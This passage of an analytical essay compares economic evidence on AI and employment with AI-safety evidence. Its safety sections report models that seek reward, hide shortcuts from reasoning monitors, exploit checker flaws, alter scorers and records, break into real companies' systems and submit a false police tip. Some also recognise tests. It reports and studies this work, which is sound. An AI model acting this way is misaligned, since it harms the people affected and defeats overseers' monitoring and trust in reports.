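Assigning a fixed task solves this problem, because participants don't choose their work and none of them has to go without AI. But it measures the gain from using a better model, while economists need the gain from using AI at all. They could chain several such trials together, each comparing a model with the one before it, but only if the gains carry over from one kind of task to another.

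Trials in other occupations mostly find gains, though the size depends on the task. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which covers consultants, data analysts and managers, reports that people with access to an AI model worked faster and that expert graders scored their work 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale, an improvement of 18%. The gain was 0.82 points for ordinary tasks and 0.27 for agentic tasks, which involve a chain of actions. The true gain for agentic tasks could be zero, and the difference between the two gains could be due to chance.

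*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) tested an AI agent built for identity administrators, who control which employees can log in to which systems. The agent raised administrators' accuracy by 48% and cut the time they took by 43%. On the task of finding missing rules, accuracy more than tripled.

The design of a tool also affects how much it helps. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for checking debt cases that a court may decide without hearing from the debtor, and reviewers became both faster and more accurate. It also describes an earlier experiment with 206 law students, in which those who saw AI highlights on a legal complaint finished 30% sooner with no measured loss of quality, while those who saw AI summaries did no better.

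In customer service, the results depend on what researchers measure. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) is a field experiment at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. AI improved how staff interacted with customers but not how often they solved the customers' problems. It also disrupted the routines of the best performers. Earlier research had suggested that such tools help weaker staff by passing on the habits of stronger ones. AI would appear to work well to an employer who looked only at the quality of conversations, even though the rate of solved problems gave no reason to cut staff.

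### From faster tasks to fewer jobs

Several steps separate any of these results from a change in employment. The first is the step from one task to a whole piece of work. Legal benchmarks illustrate the difference, because some give partial credit and others require a model to get everything right. On one of the strict measures that *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) collects, no model met every criterion on any legal matter as of October 2026. Even a model that makes few errors can do badly by that standard. If a job has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently 95% of the time, it meets all 20 only 36% of the time. A company's own lawyers can use such a model for drafts, but the company can't drop its outside law firm unless somebody checks the work.

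Researchers at MIT and the Wharton School examined data on more than 100,000 developers. Coding agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741% and proposed changes by 65%, but software releases by only 20%, according to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*. The researchers attribute the difference to human bottlenecks in the later stages. Developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those who adopted it may have differed from those who didn't. Still, a trial that counted lines of code would have overstated the gain in finished software many times over.

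The firm then has to decide how many people it needs. As with the copywriters in the task model, that depends on how much more its customers buy. A trial can't measure this, because its participants work on assigned tasks while prices and orders stay the same.

The last step is to extend results from one firm to the whole labour market. If half the translators in a city received AI by lottery and won clients from the other half, a comparison of the two groups would show a large rise in earnings for those with AI. If every translator then got the same tool, most of that rise might disappear, because it came from taking other translators' clients rather than from new business. Economists would also need to know where displaced translators went next and what they earned there.

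Experiments could narrow some of these gaps. A company with hundreds of branches could introduce AI in randomly chosen ones first, then compare vacancies, dismissals and starting pay between the two groups a year or two later. That would directly test the link between productivity and hiring. It wouldn't measure what happens to competitors, and by the time the results came in, the company would probably be using a much better model.

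### Experiments on what models pursue

An AI model that aims to serve its users and one that aims only at a high score behave identically as long as the scoring rewards what users want. This makes it hard to test the theory, discussed above, that reinforcement learning favours reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish the two aims. They taught a model that its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training, rewarded one thing and that its users or developers wanted another.

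They did this with invented documents. For each belief they had a language model write about 4,600 memos, news articles, papers and other texts describing a world in which the belief was true, and then trained the model on them. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and users preferred double ones. Another copy learned the reverse. The two copies then wrote code, and the researchers counted the quotation marks:

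gap = (share of single quotes when the grader prefers single and users prefer double) − (share of single quotes when the grader prefers double and users prefer single)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Neither style of quotation mark is better, so a model has no independent reason to switch. The two parties' tastes have to conflict, because when the researchers described only one party's taste in early attempts, models seemed to infer that everyone else shared it. For their main results they convert the shares to log-odds, because a share already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

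To check the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version had been trained to please. It was weakest for the user-pleasing version, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already did.

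The main experiment used four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that developed its capabilities and included no safety training. Later snapshots sided more with the grader, though the trend was clear on only two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two. Reactions to conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed comparatively little. If the later snapshots were simply absorbing the documents better because they were more capable, those reactions should have grown stronger too.

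Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could finish the job only by using it. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task | Model learned that the grader rewards honesty |
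|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about two in the early snapshot and by about 68 in the late one. The 87% is close to the late snapshot's rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents made a dishonest model honest rather than corrupting an honest one. They did this by teaching it that honesty earned reward, even though they also stated that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

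The method also identified models known to cheat. Training gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. The same kind of training raised Kimi K2.5's shift only from 2 to 15 points. These results, together with vigji's failure to find the effect in Olmo 3, suggest that the strength of reward-seeking varies a lot between models and training methods.

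Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text, or have another AI read it, to look for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end, so someone who checked only the reasoning would have missed more than a third of them by then.

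In a comparable run where the scoring process had no access to the reasoning, talk about cheating stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the difference, though two runs are limited evidence. Anthropic made the same mistake as Google when it accidentally exposed about 8% of its models' written reasoning to the reward process, in a run discussed in Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Google now avoids training directly against its monitors, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

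Google DeepMind set 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on 71 mathematical problems, with a shared library and a forum, and told them not to cheat. They solved 37 problems in the first hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and word of it spread through the group in 27 minutes (Constantin, 2026, *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*). According to Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026), nine agents used the flaw deliberately, and five more resisted at first but gave in after seeing others get ahead. Another 24 refused, and some of them reported the cheats. The other 62 never noticed the flaw.

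Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 37% cheated despite a clear instruction and a warning that the researchers would catch them. All 100 agents were copies of one model, so small differences in what each agent saw and when must have determined which ones cheated. That makes it hard to describe a model as simply honest or dishonest. But the agents influenced one another, so the experiment is closer to one observation of a group than to 100 separate observations, and DeepMind had no second group to compare it with.

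### The objection that model tests are artificial

Critics can fairly object that the strange behaviour researchers report may come from the unrealistic situations they build, such as a company whose leadership cares deeply about quotation marks. A model may also treat a scenario as fiction, or recognise it as a test and do what it thinks the testers want. Højmark and colleagues found one model reasoning that it should side with users because graders would reward that, and another treating a stated grader preference as a trap. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the International AI Safety Report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable.

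One reply is that a comparison can still be valid in an artificial setting. Both copies of the late o3 snapshot faced the same contrived task with the same supervisor, and one broke its promise almost ten times as often as the other. The artificial setting can't explain that difference unless it affected only one of them. Højmark and colleagues also planted the beliefs through training rather than in the instructions, to give the model less reason to suspect a test. They searched its answers and found no clear sign that it doubted those beliefs.

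The reply is stronger for the other two results, which came from training and research runs in which something went wrong. Google didn't set out to tempt its model, and nobody at DeepMind planted the flaw for the agents to find. A model can also take harmful actions when it mistakes a real situation for a test. During a security exercise, Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies whose names matched those of fictional targets, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*. Google said that the model mistook the sites for part of the test and stopped in all three cases.

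The objection that models can recognise tests undermines reassuring results at least as much as alarming ones like these. A model that behaves well because it has noticed that someone is grading it is doing what researchers call reward-seeking, and its good behaviour is weak evidence about what it does at other times.

But none of these replies establishes how often models behave this way in ordinary use. The 87% applies to one unreleased snapshot, tested on one task after unusual training. Højmark and colleagues say that their findings hold only for the kinds of task they tested. A sceptic can accept every number in the paper and still think that released models, with safety training and ordinary instructions, rarely behave this way.

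### From a broken promise to a superintelligence

Moving from tests to ordinary use is only the first step towards the outcome people fear, and may be the easiest. The second step is moving from seeking reward to seeking power. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues doesn't test whether one leads to the other, and it can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that earns reward to protect some other goal. Carlsmith's argument requires a goal that extends well beyond the current task.

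The third step is from today's models to far more capable ones, and the fourth is from an attempt to take control to a successful one. Researchers can repeat the same test on each new model to see whether the gap grows, which would be much better evidence than four snapshots of a single run. But the change that matters is from models people can correct to models they can't, and all the data will come from before that change. A misaligned system has reason to behave well until then, so even a long record of good behaviour might not show what it would do afterwards.

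Researchers could imitate that situation on a small scale, for example by giving a strong model a much weaker overseer and checking its work afterwards with better tools. They can also study a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues describe work at Anthropic in which a monitor of internal activity found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. For Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Such measurements depend less on what a model discloses, but they still concern models that people can switch off.

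The gap is therefore wider on the superintelligence side. There are many steps between a faster task and a change in national employment, but firms have hired and fired in response to new machines for centuries, and economists can measure something at each step. Nobody has observed the last two steps from reward-seeking to loss of control.

Yet the first steps in the argument for superintelligence risk are easier to study. Højmark and colleagues made 36 altered versions of each o3 snapshot for the quotation-mark experiment and related ones. Economists can't copy a firm and give AI to half the copies to see whether jobs are lost. Safety researchers could plausibly learn within a few years whether safety training removes reward-seeking or only teaches models to hide it, which is about as long as economists would need for a single good trial of hiring across a company's branches.

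Better AI also makes experiments harder to run in both fields. METR lost its comparison group because developers came to depend on AI, and a model that recognises tests can spoil an experiment on its honesty. The problem is less serious for economists, who can use payroll records and job advertisements when a trial fails. If a model learns to recognise every test, alignment researchers will have to rely on examining its internals or observing its behaviour in real use.

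## Evidence from AI systems in use

Outside experiments, employers decide when to adopt AI, and AI agents sometimes misbehave without anyone trying to provoke them. To study these cases, researchers in both fields have to use records that other people kept for their own purposes. Economists use payrolls, tax registers and household surveys, and safety researchers use logs of what AI agents wrote and did.

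### From job titles to AI exposure

Payroll records don't show whether a worker uses AI, or whether a firm left a job unfilled because AI could do the work, so economists use exposure scores instead. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2024) provides a widely used set, based on whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. A task counts in full if the model alone could save that much time, and half if it would need extra software. An occupation with ten tasks, four of which count in full and two of which count half, scores 0.5. Economists match each job title on a payroll to an occupation, look up its score, sort the occupations into five groups by exposure, and compare how employment has changed in each group.

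These scores are a weak stand-in for actual use. Two customer-service workers get the same score even if one employer has installed a chatbot and the other has banned chatbots. On its own, this would tend to make the comparison understate AI's effect, because every group would mix users with non-users. A more serious problem is that exposed occupations differ from the rest in other ways. They are mostly office jobs, and many require a degree, while the least exposed occupations include manual labour and cleaning. Anything else that hurts young office workers can therefore look like an effect of AI.

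The Anthropic Economic Index measures actual use more directly. It sorts conversations with Anthropic's Claude models by work task and by whether the user hands the task over or works on it with Claude. However, it covers only one company's products, and its data can't be linked to individual payrolls.

### A 19% gap for young workers

The best-known American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses both measures. It analyses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. It follows a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It finds no widespread job displacement. Employment in these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

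Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. The study reports this as a 19% gap, because for every 100 young workers each set of occupations had at the start, the exposed set had 89 at the end, which is 19% less than the other set's 110. The same calculation a year earlier gave 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

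The 19% figure isn't the share of young workers who lost their jobs, partly because it counts some people twice. If exposed and less exposed occupations each start with 100 workers and five move from the first group to the second, the totals become 95 and 105, a gap of almost 10% even though everyone still has a job. Such moves can't explain the whole gap, because total employment in this age group fell by about 2% while employment in every older group grew.

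Firms made most of the adjustment by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. This matches the earlier advertising agency example. Base pay has hardly changed, though the data leave out bonuses and shares, which are an important part of pay in many exposed jobs.

The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the use of Claude to take over tasks. The difference was about 4 points for people aged 26 to 30 and less than 1 point for those over 40. There was no such decline with greater use of Claude to work together on tasks, which was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. An explanation that doesn't involve AI would have to account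 for both patterns.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that rates do not explain well a fall concentrated among beginners. Occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, also tend to have low exposure to AI. But their measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and works best for industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software firms and other office employers.

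Another possibility is that firms hired too many people during the pandemic and have been correcting the mistake. The data partly support this. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the earlier rise and were complete by November 2022. Over-hiring can't easily explain the other 17. The pattern also changes little when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations or technology firms, so it isn't confined to technology.

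Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. The table compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, at firms with records going back to 2018. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Other factors taken into account | Gap in growth (percentage points) | Approximate range |
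|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and adjusting for all three factors leaves a gap that could be zero. If something else has hurt young graduates, such as poor schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is more accurate. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. The gap also appears among occupations that employ few graduates, so a problem specific to graduates can't explain all of it.

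The ADP figures may not hold for the whole country either. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the confidence interval includes zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly on education, health care and public administration. A revision of the survey's population weights explains part of the difference. Young people may also have found work at small new firms, which ADP's data underrepresent.

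Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, decline to call the gap an effect of AI. They also acknowledge that after they improved their data processing, estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to technical choices. Earlier versions of the study used such estimates as the headline figure. A reasonable reading is that AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some office occupations, though the reduction could be anywhere from slight to most of the 19%.

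### Why other studies find less

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, asked workers whether they used AI instead of relying on exposure scores. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official registers of earnings and hours. They compared how earnings changed for users and non-users, and for workers whose employers did or didn't encourage chatbots. They found no significant effect in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. Users reported saving only about 3% of their working time, and little of that was passed on as higher pay.

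The Danish study has much better data on who uses AI than the ADP study, but it covers an earlier period, before AI agents were common. It also compares earnings only among people who already had jobs. If employers respond to AI mainly by not hiring beginners, as the ADP data suggest, this comparison would leave out the people affected.

The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the whole US labour market. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues used a public monthly survey to measure how much the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release, and compared this with the years after computers and the internet arrived. If clerks fall from 10% of workers to 8% and nurses rise by the same amount, the mix has changed by 2 percentage points. The researchers found no discernible disruption. The mix was changing only slightly faster than in the earlier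 periods, and the change had begun before ChatGPT's release.

This result is compatible with the 19% gap. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed occupation groups. An 11% fall in employment among that 57% is at most 0.11 × 0.57 × 0.10, or about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. A loss that small would be hard to detect in a measure of the whole labour market, though it matters a great deal to people looking for a first job.

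*AI and Coder Employment* (2026), by Crane and Soto at the Federal Reserve Board, focuses on programmers. They use AI heavily, so any effect on employment should show up among them early. But their employers also had some of the strongest reasons to cut back that had nothing to do with AI. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and a 2022 tax change stopped US firms from deducting software development costs immediately. The ADP study is useful here because it finds much the same gap when it leaves programmers out.

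Each of these studies covers a fixed period, and AI has been improving faster than economists publish. To keep measurements current, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab has launched a set of AI Economic Indicators, including a Canaries Dashboard that Brynjolfsson and colleagues update every month. Regular data would let economists make predictions and then check them. For instance, if over-hiring caused the gap, the gap should stop growing. If AI caused it and is learning to do more experienced people's work, the gap should spread to older workers.

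### The attack on Hugging Face

Safety researchers have no monthly series of this kind. Their evidence from AI in use comes largely from incidents, and one of the most closely studied happened in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software and, as proof, retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets.

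METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why the agents did it. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with access to more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning, so these agents had less reason to disguise theirs than the Google model whose reasoning was accidentally penalised.

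Many of the agents had been set impossible tasks by mistake, because the flaw they had to use did not allow a break-in. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden strings anyway. They could have passed by handing those strings in, because OpenAI had never set up a check on how they were obtained. But the agents believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject a string obtained by the wrong method, so they began looking for ways to fool or alter the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

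The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Of the 533 that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before it started, more than 90% joined in. In their written reasoning, they said that research into cheating would be useful to all of them and that they wanted to help their peers. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chance of a passing score. This doesn't quite fit a system that cares only about its own reward, though agents recruiting for these experiments often chose volunteers that had little left to lose. At least one agent refused to take part, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong.

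At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed interest in falsifying the records of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. In every explanation METR found, the agents aimed to fool the automated scorer and never mentioned fooling people. But the altered records would still have misled anyone who relied on them.

The incident matters for the theory of superintelligence risk in two ways. First, agents with a trivial goal gathered passwords, access and allies because these helped them reach it, as instrumental convergence predicts. Second, the agents could tell that their actions were wrong, and most of them went ahead anyway, which supports the earlier reply to Thorstad that a model can know what is right without doing it.

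Even so, they were trying to get a passing score on a test. METR found no sign that they sought power for any larger purpose, but it didn't investigate whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The attack on Hugging Face ended when the company cut off their access on 13 July, so it falls short of a loss of control. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, still calls it a major warning shot that might be the last.

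### Anthropic's unintended actions

Anthropic has published several reports on its own models' misbehaviour. One of them, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes milder cases than the attack on Hugging Face. Claude models exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026), Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given.

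The individual cases suggest a mixture of motives and mistakes. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one in which a model got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a weakness in the university's server and used it to complete the calculation, which fits the idea of persistence. Another case looks like an ordinary error. The smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected a confirmation page to follow.

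Haiku also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and its instructions didn't forbid submitting forms. Judging from the record, Anthropic thinks Haiku was producing sample content and didn't intend to deceive anyone. The police objected that Haiku had presented an invention as the memory of someone who knew about a killing. A system can cause this kind of harm without any hostile goal, so the number of harmful acts is a poor measure of how many systems are misaligned.

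Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, as the Hugging Face attack did. Models from two companies therefore seem to tend to keep going when they should stop. This might come from training that rewards finished tasks, but incident reports can't establish that. Safety researchers could test it by giving some copies of a model solvable tasks and others impossible ones, then comparing how often each group breaks the rules.

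### Counting incidents

Anthropic's reports also show how much the number of known incidents depends on which records people search. The company first searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three cases of Claude breaking into real organisations' systems. It had missed a set of records containing a fourth case, from January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four cases and no others as serious.

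Four in 481 million is less than one in 100 million, but most of those records came from situations in which Claude had no chance to break into anything. The figure is therefore a poor measure of what Claude does when it has the chance. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a more useful proportion. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on breaking into a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Ordinary users don't work under those conditions, so the 21% can't be used to estimate everyday risk, but the institute could repeat the test on the next model to see whether the proportion falls.

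The conditions of a test also affect what we can infer about a model's motives from an incident. In the four break-ins, Anthropic's instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this untrue. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude believed the instructions. If a model attacks a company it thinks is imaginary, that is evidence of recklessness at most. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were exceeding their task, so that incident is more worrying than the four break-ins.

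### Comparison groups

Labour economists need a comparison group because young people's employment rises and falls for many reasons, but safety researchers can show that something is possible with a single well-documented case. One such case refuted the idea that agents would never organise a large attack that nobody had asked for. The attack's immediate cause is also clearer, because the logs record which agents did what, while economists still disagree about how much of the 19% gap is due to AI.

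A single case can't show how often such incidents happen, whether they are becoming more common, or what in a model's training caused them. A run of incidents could mean that models are behaving worse, that companies are running more agents, or that companies have started searching their records. The figure of more than 90% from the Hugging Face attack can't be applied to agents in general. It covers only agents that had already found the others, often while looking for a way to cheat. These agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, and they influenced one another.

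Economists have not seen mass displacement, and no AI system has permanently escaped human control. Researchers in both fields therefore treat smaller events as early signs of the outcomes they fear most. Economists can measure both the signs and the outcome in jobs, so they can track whether a shortfall spreads to older workers and other occupations or shrinks. Safety researchers have no such common unit, and counting more incidents like the July one wouldn't show how close current models are to escaping control.

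### Who holds the records

Economists draw on several independent sources. ADP's records are private, and the firms in them are anonymous, so researchers can't check which ones adopted AI. ADP also helps fund the Stanford lab and may review the study to protect confidential information. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish the occupation-level results behind their charts and offer their code on request, and anyone can compare the findings with government surveys. They made that comparison themselves and found that the gap is much larger at ADP's clients than in the country as a whole. A Census Bureau study by Tucker (2026), which uses government records, finds a similar pattern by age and industry.

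In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI held nearly all the evidence and set the terms on which others could read it. METR took no payment except about $400,000 in free computing credits, and says OpenAI was forthcoming and redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report states. But the agreed scope ended on 13 July and excluded similar message boards that agents had used in training since May, as well as the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They also acknowledge that they made some decisions about the report partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators.

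Outsiders can check small parts of such accounts. Hugging Face published its own timeline of the attack, and the Philadelphia police found the false tip in their files, marked as spam. But the police only looked after Anthropic told them about the tip, more than two months after it arrived, and Anthropic doesn't name most of the organisations affected. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months. The reader who commented on LessWrong wants legislation to compel access after serious incidents, modelled on the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

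Companies could make the evidence much more useful without publishing all their records. If each developer reported every month the number of agent runs with internet access, the number of records it had searched, and the number in which it found unauthorised actions, outsiders could compare models and follow trends. Economists also depend partly on these companies. They use the Anthropic Economic Index to tell where AI replaces workers and where it assists them, and the index comes from Anthropic's own records of how people use Claude.

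## Tests of proposed remedies

Better records might show how much of the 19% gap in young people's employment is due to AI, but governments would still need to know what to do about it. Likewise, engineers can know why a model cheats without having a reliable way to stop it. Economists have tested many remedies against a comparison group, mostly among people who lost their jobs in ordinary times. Alignment researchers have a shorter record of testing remedies, all of it on models that people can still correct.

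### Retraining

Retraining was the remedy economists favoured at Asilomar in 2017. The US government had already commissioned a large randomised trial of it, and Mathematica Policy Research's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018) reports the results. A lottery at job centres in 28 randomly chosen areas divided job seekers into three groups. The first could use every service, including publicly funded training. The second could get personal help from staff, such as job counselling, but no training from the programme. The third had only the basic services open to everyone.

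Over the next 30 months, workers offered both training and personal help earned no more than those offered only personal help, so the offer of training had no visible benefit. According to surveys, those offered only personal help earned about $7,100 (20%) more than those offered neither. Official employment records put the gain at about $3,300 (7%) over three years. By either estimate, the personal help was a good investment for taxpayers.

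The result for training is less conclusive than it looks, because people could find courses elsewhere. Half of the first group enrolled in some kind of training, but so did 41% of the second, so only nine in every 100 people in the first group trained because of the programme. If a course raised a person's earnings by 20%, the first group's average earnings would rise by less than 2%, which the trial could easily have missed.

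Other evidence is mixed. *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025) describes an earlier national trial, run from 1987 to 1992, in which training did not significantly improve employment or earnings. In *What Works?*, Card, Kluve and Weber pooled evaluations of many employment programmes and found that average effects were close to zero at first but better two to three years after a programme ended. The Mathematica trial may therefore have stopped just as some of the gains were appearing.

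The best results come from programmes that train people for particular industries and work closely with employers. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four randomised evaluations with 6,465 participants. Earnings rose by 14% to 38% in the year after training. In the three evaluations with longer follow-ups, gains of 12% to 34% remained five to 11 years after enrolment, mainly because participants had moved into better-paid jobs.

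One of these programmes, Year Up, gives people aged 18 to 24 six months of classes in subjects such as information technology, then a six-month internship. In the seventh year, its participants earned 30% more than the comparison group, according to Evidence-Based Programs' *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers*. But Year Up selects motivated applicants, so its results may not hold for everyone else. Some industry programmes don't raise earnings at all, according to MDRC's *Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years*.

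Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether federal training protects people from automation. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, analysed about 23 million records from the current US programme. They scored each person from −1 to 1 on changes in pay and in how routine their work was, with 0 meaning no change. The median score was 0.01, and 27% of people went back to the same occupation. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, found much larger benefits for people from occupations highly exposed to AI. Training raised their earnings by about $3,000 a quarter in 2022–24, up from about $1,000 before 2020, mostly because they moved into less exposed work.

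These findings conflict less than they seem to. Only about 5% of the people in Jacobs and Canedy's data received any retraining, while the other team compared people who were retrained with similar people who got only job-search help. The two teams also measured different things. For example, a payroll clerk who becomes a copywriter has left routine work but is more exposed to language models. Neither team could assign training by lottery, so part of the gain may reflect who chose to train.

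### Wage insurance

Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and accept a worse-paid one. Under a US scheme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, people aged 50 or over can receive up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone who earned $40,000 and takes a job at $32,000 could get up to $4,000 a year. Younger workers get extended unemployment benefits instead and have to attend training.

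The age limit creates a natural comparison, because a worker laid off at 50 is much like one laid off at 49. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used this comparison to study 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which lowers employment, so they made a second comparison with workers whose trade assistance claims the government had rejected.

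Eligibility for wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years. The difference disappeared after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more than those just too young to qualify, who averaged $68,630. The eligible workers returned to work sooner, though not to better jobs. The scheme also paid for itself, because the government collected more tax and paid less in unemployment benefits.

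It is less clear whether wage insurance beats training in the long run. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) used records from Virginia and found that the two may have similar long-run effects. But training itself may not help much. Jacobs describes a study in which people in the trade programme were still working less, and earning slightly less, than similar workers four years after losing their jobs.

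### Unconditional cash

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has often argued that some form of basic income may become necessary as AI replaces workers. That belief motivated a US trial of cash payments. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million paid out, through the research organisation OpenResearch.

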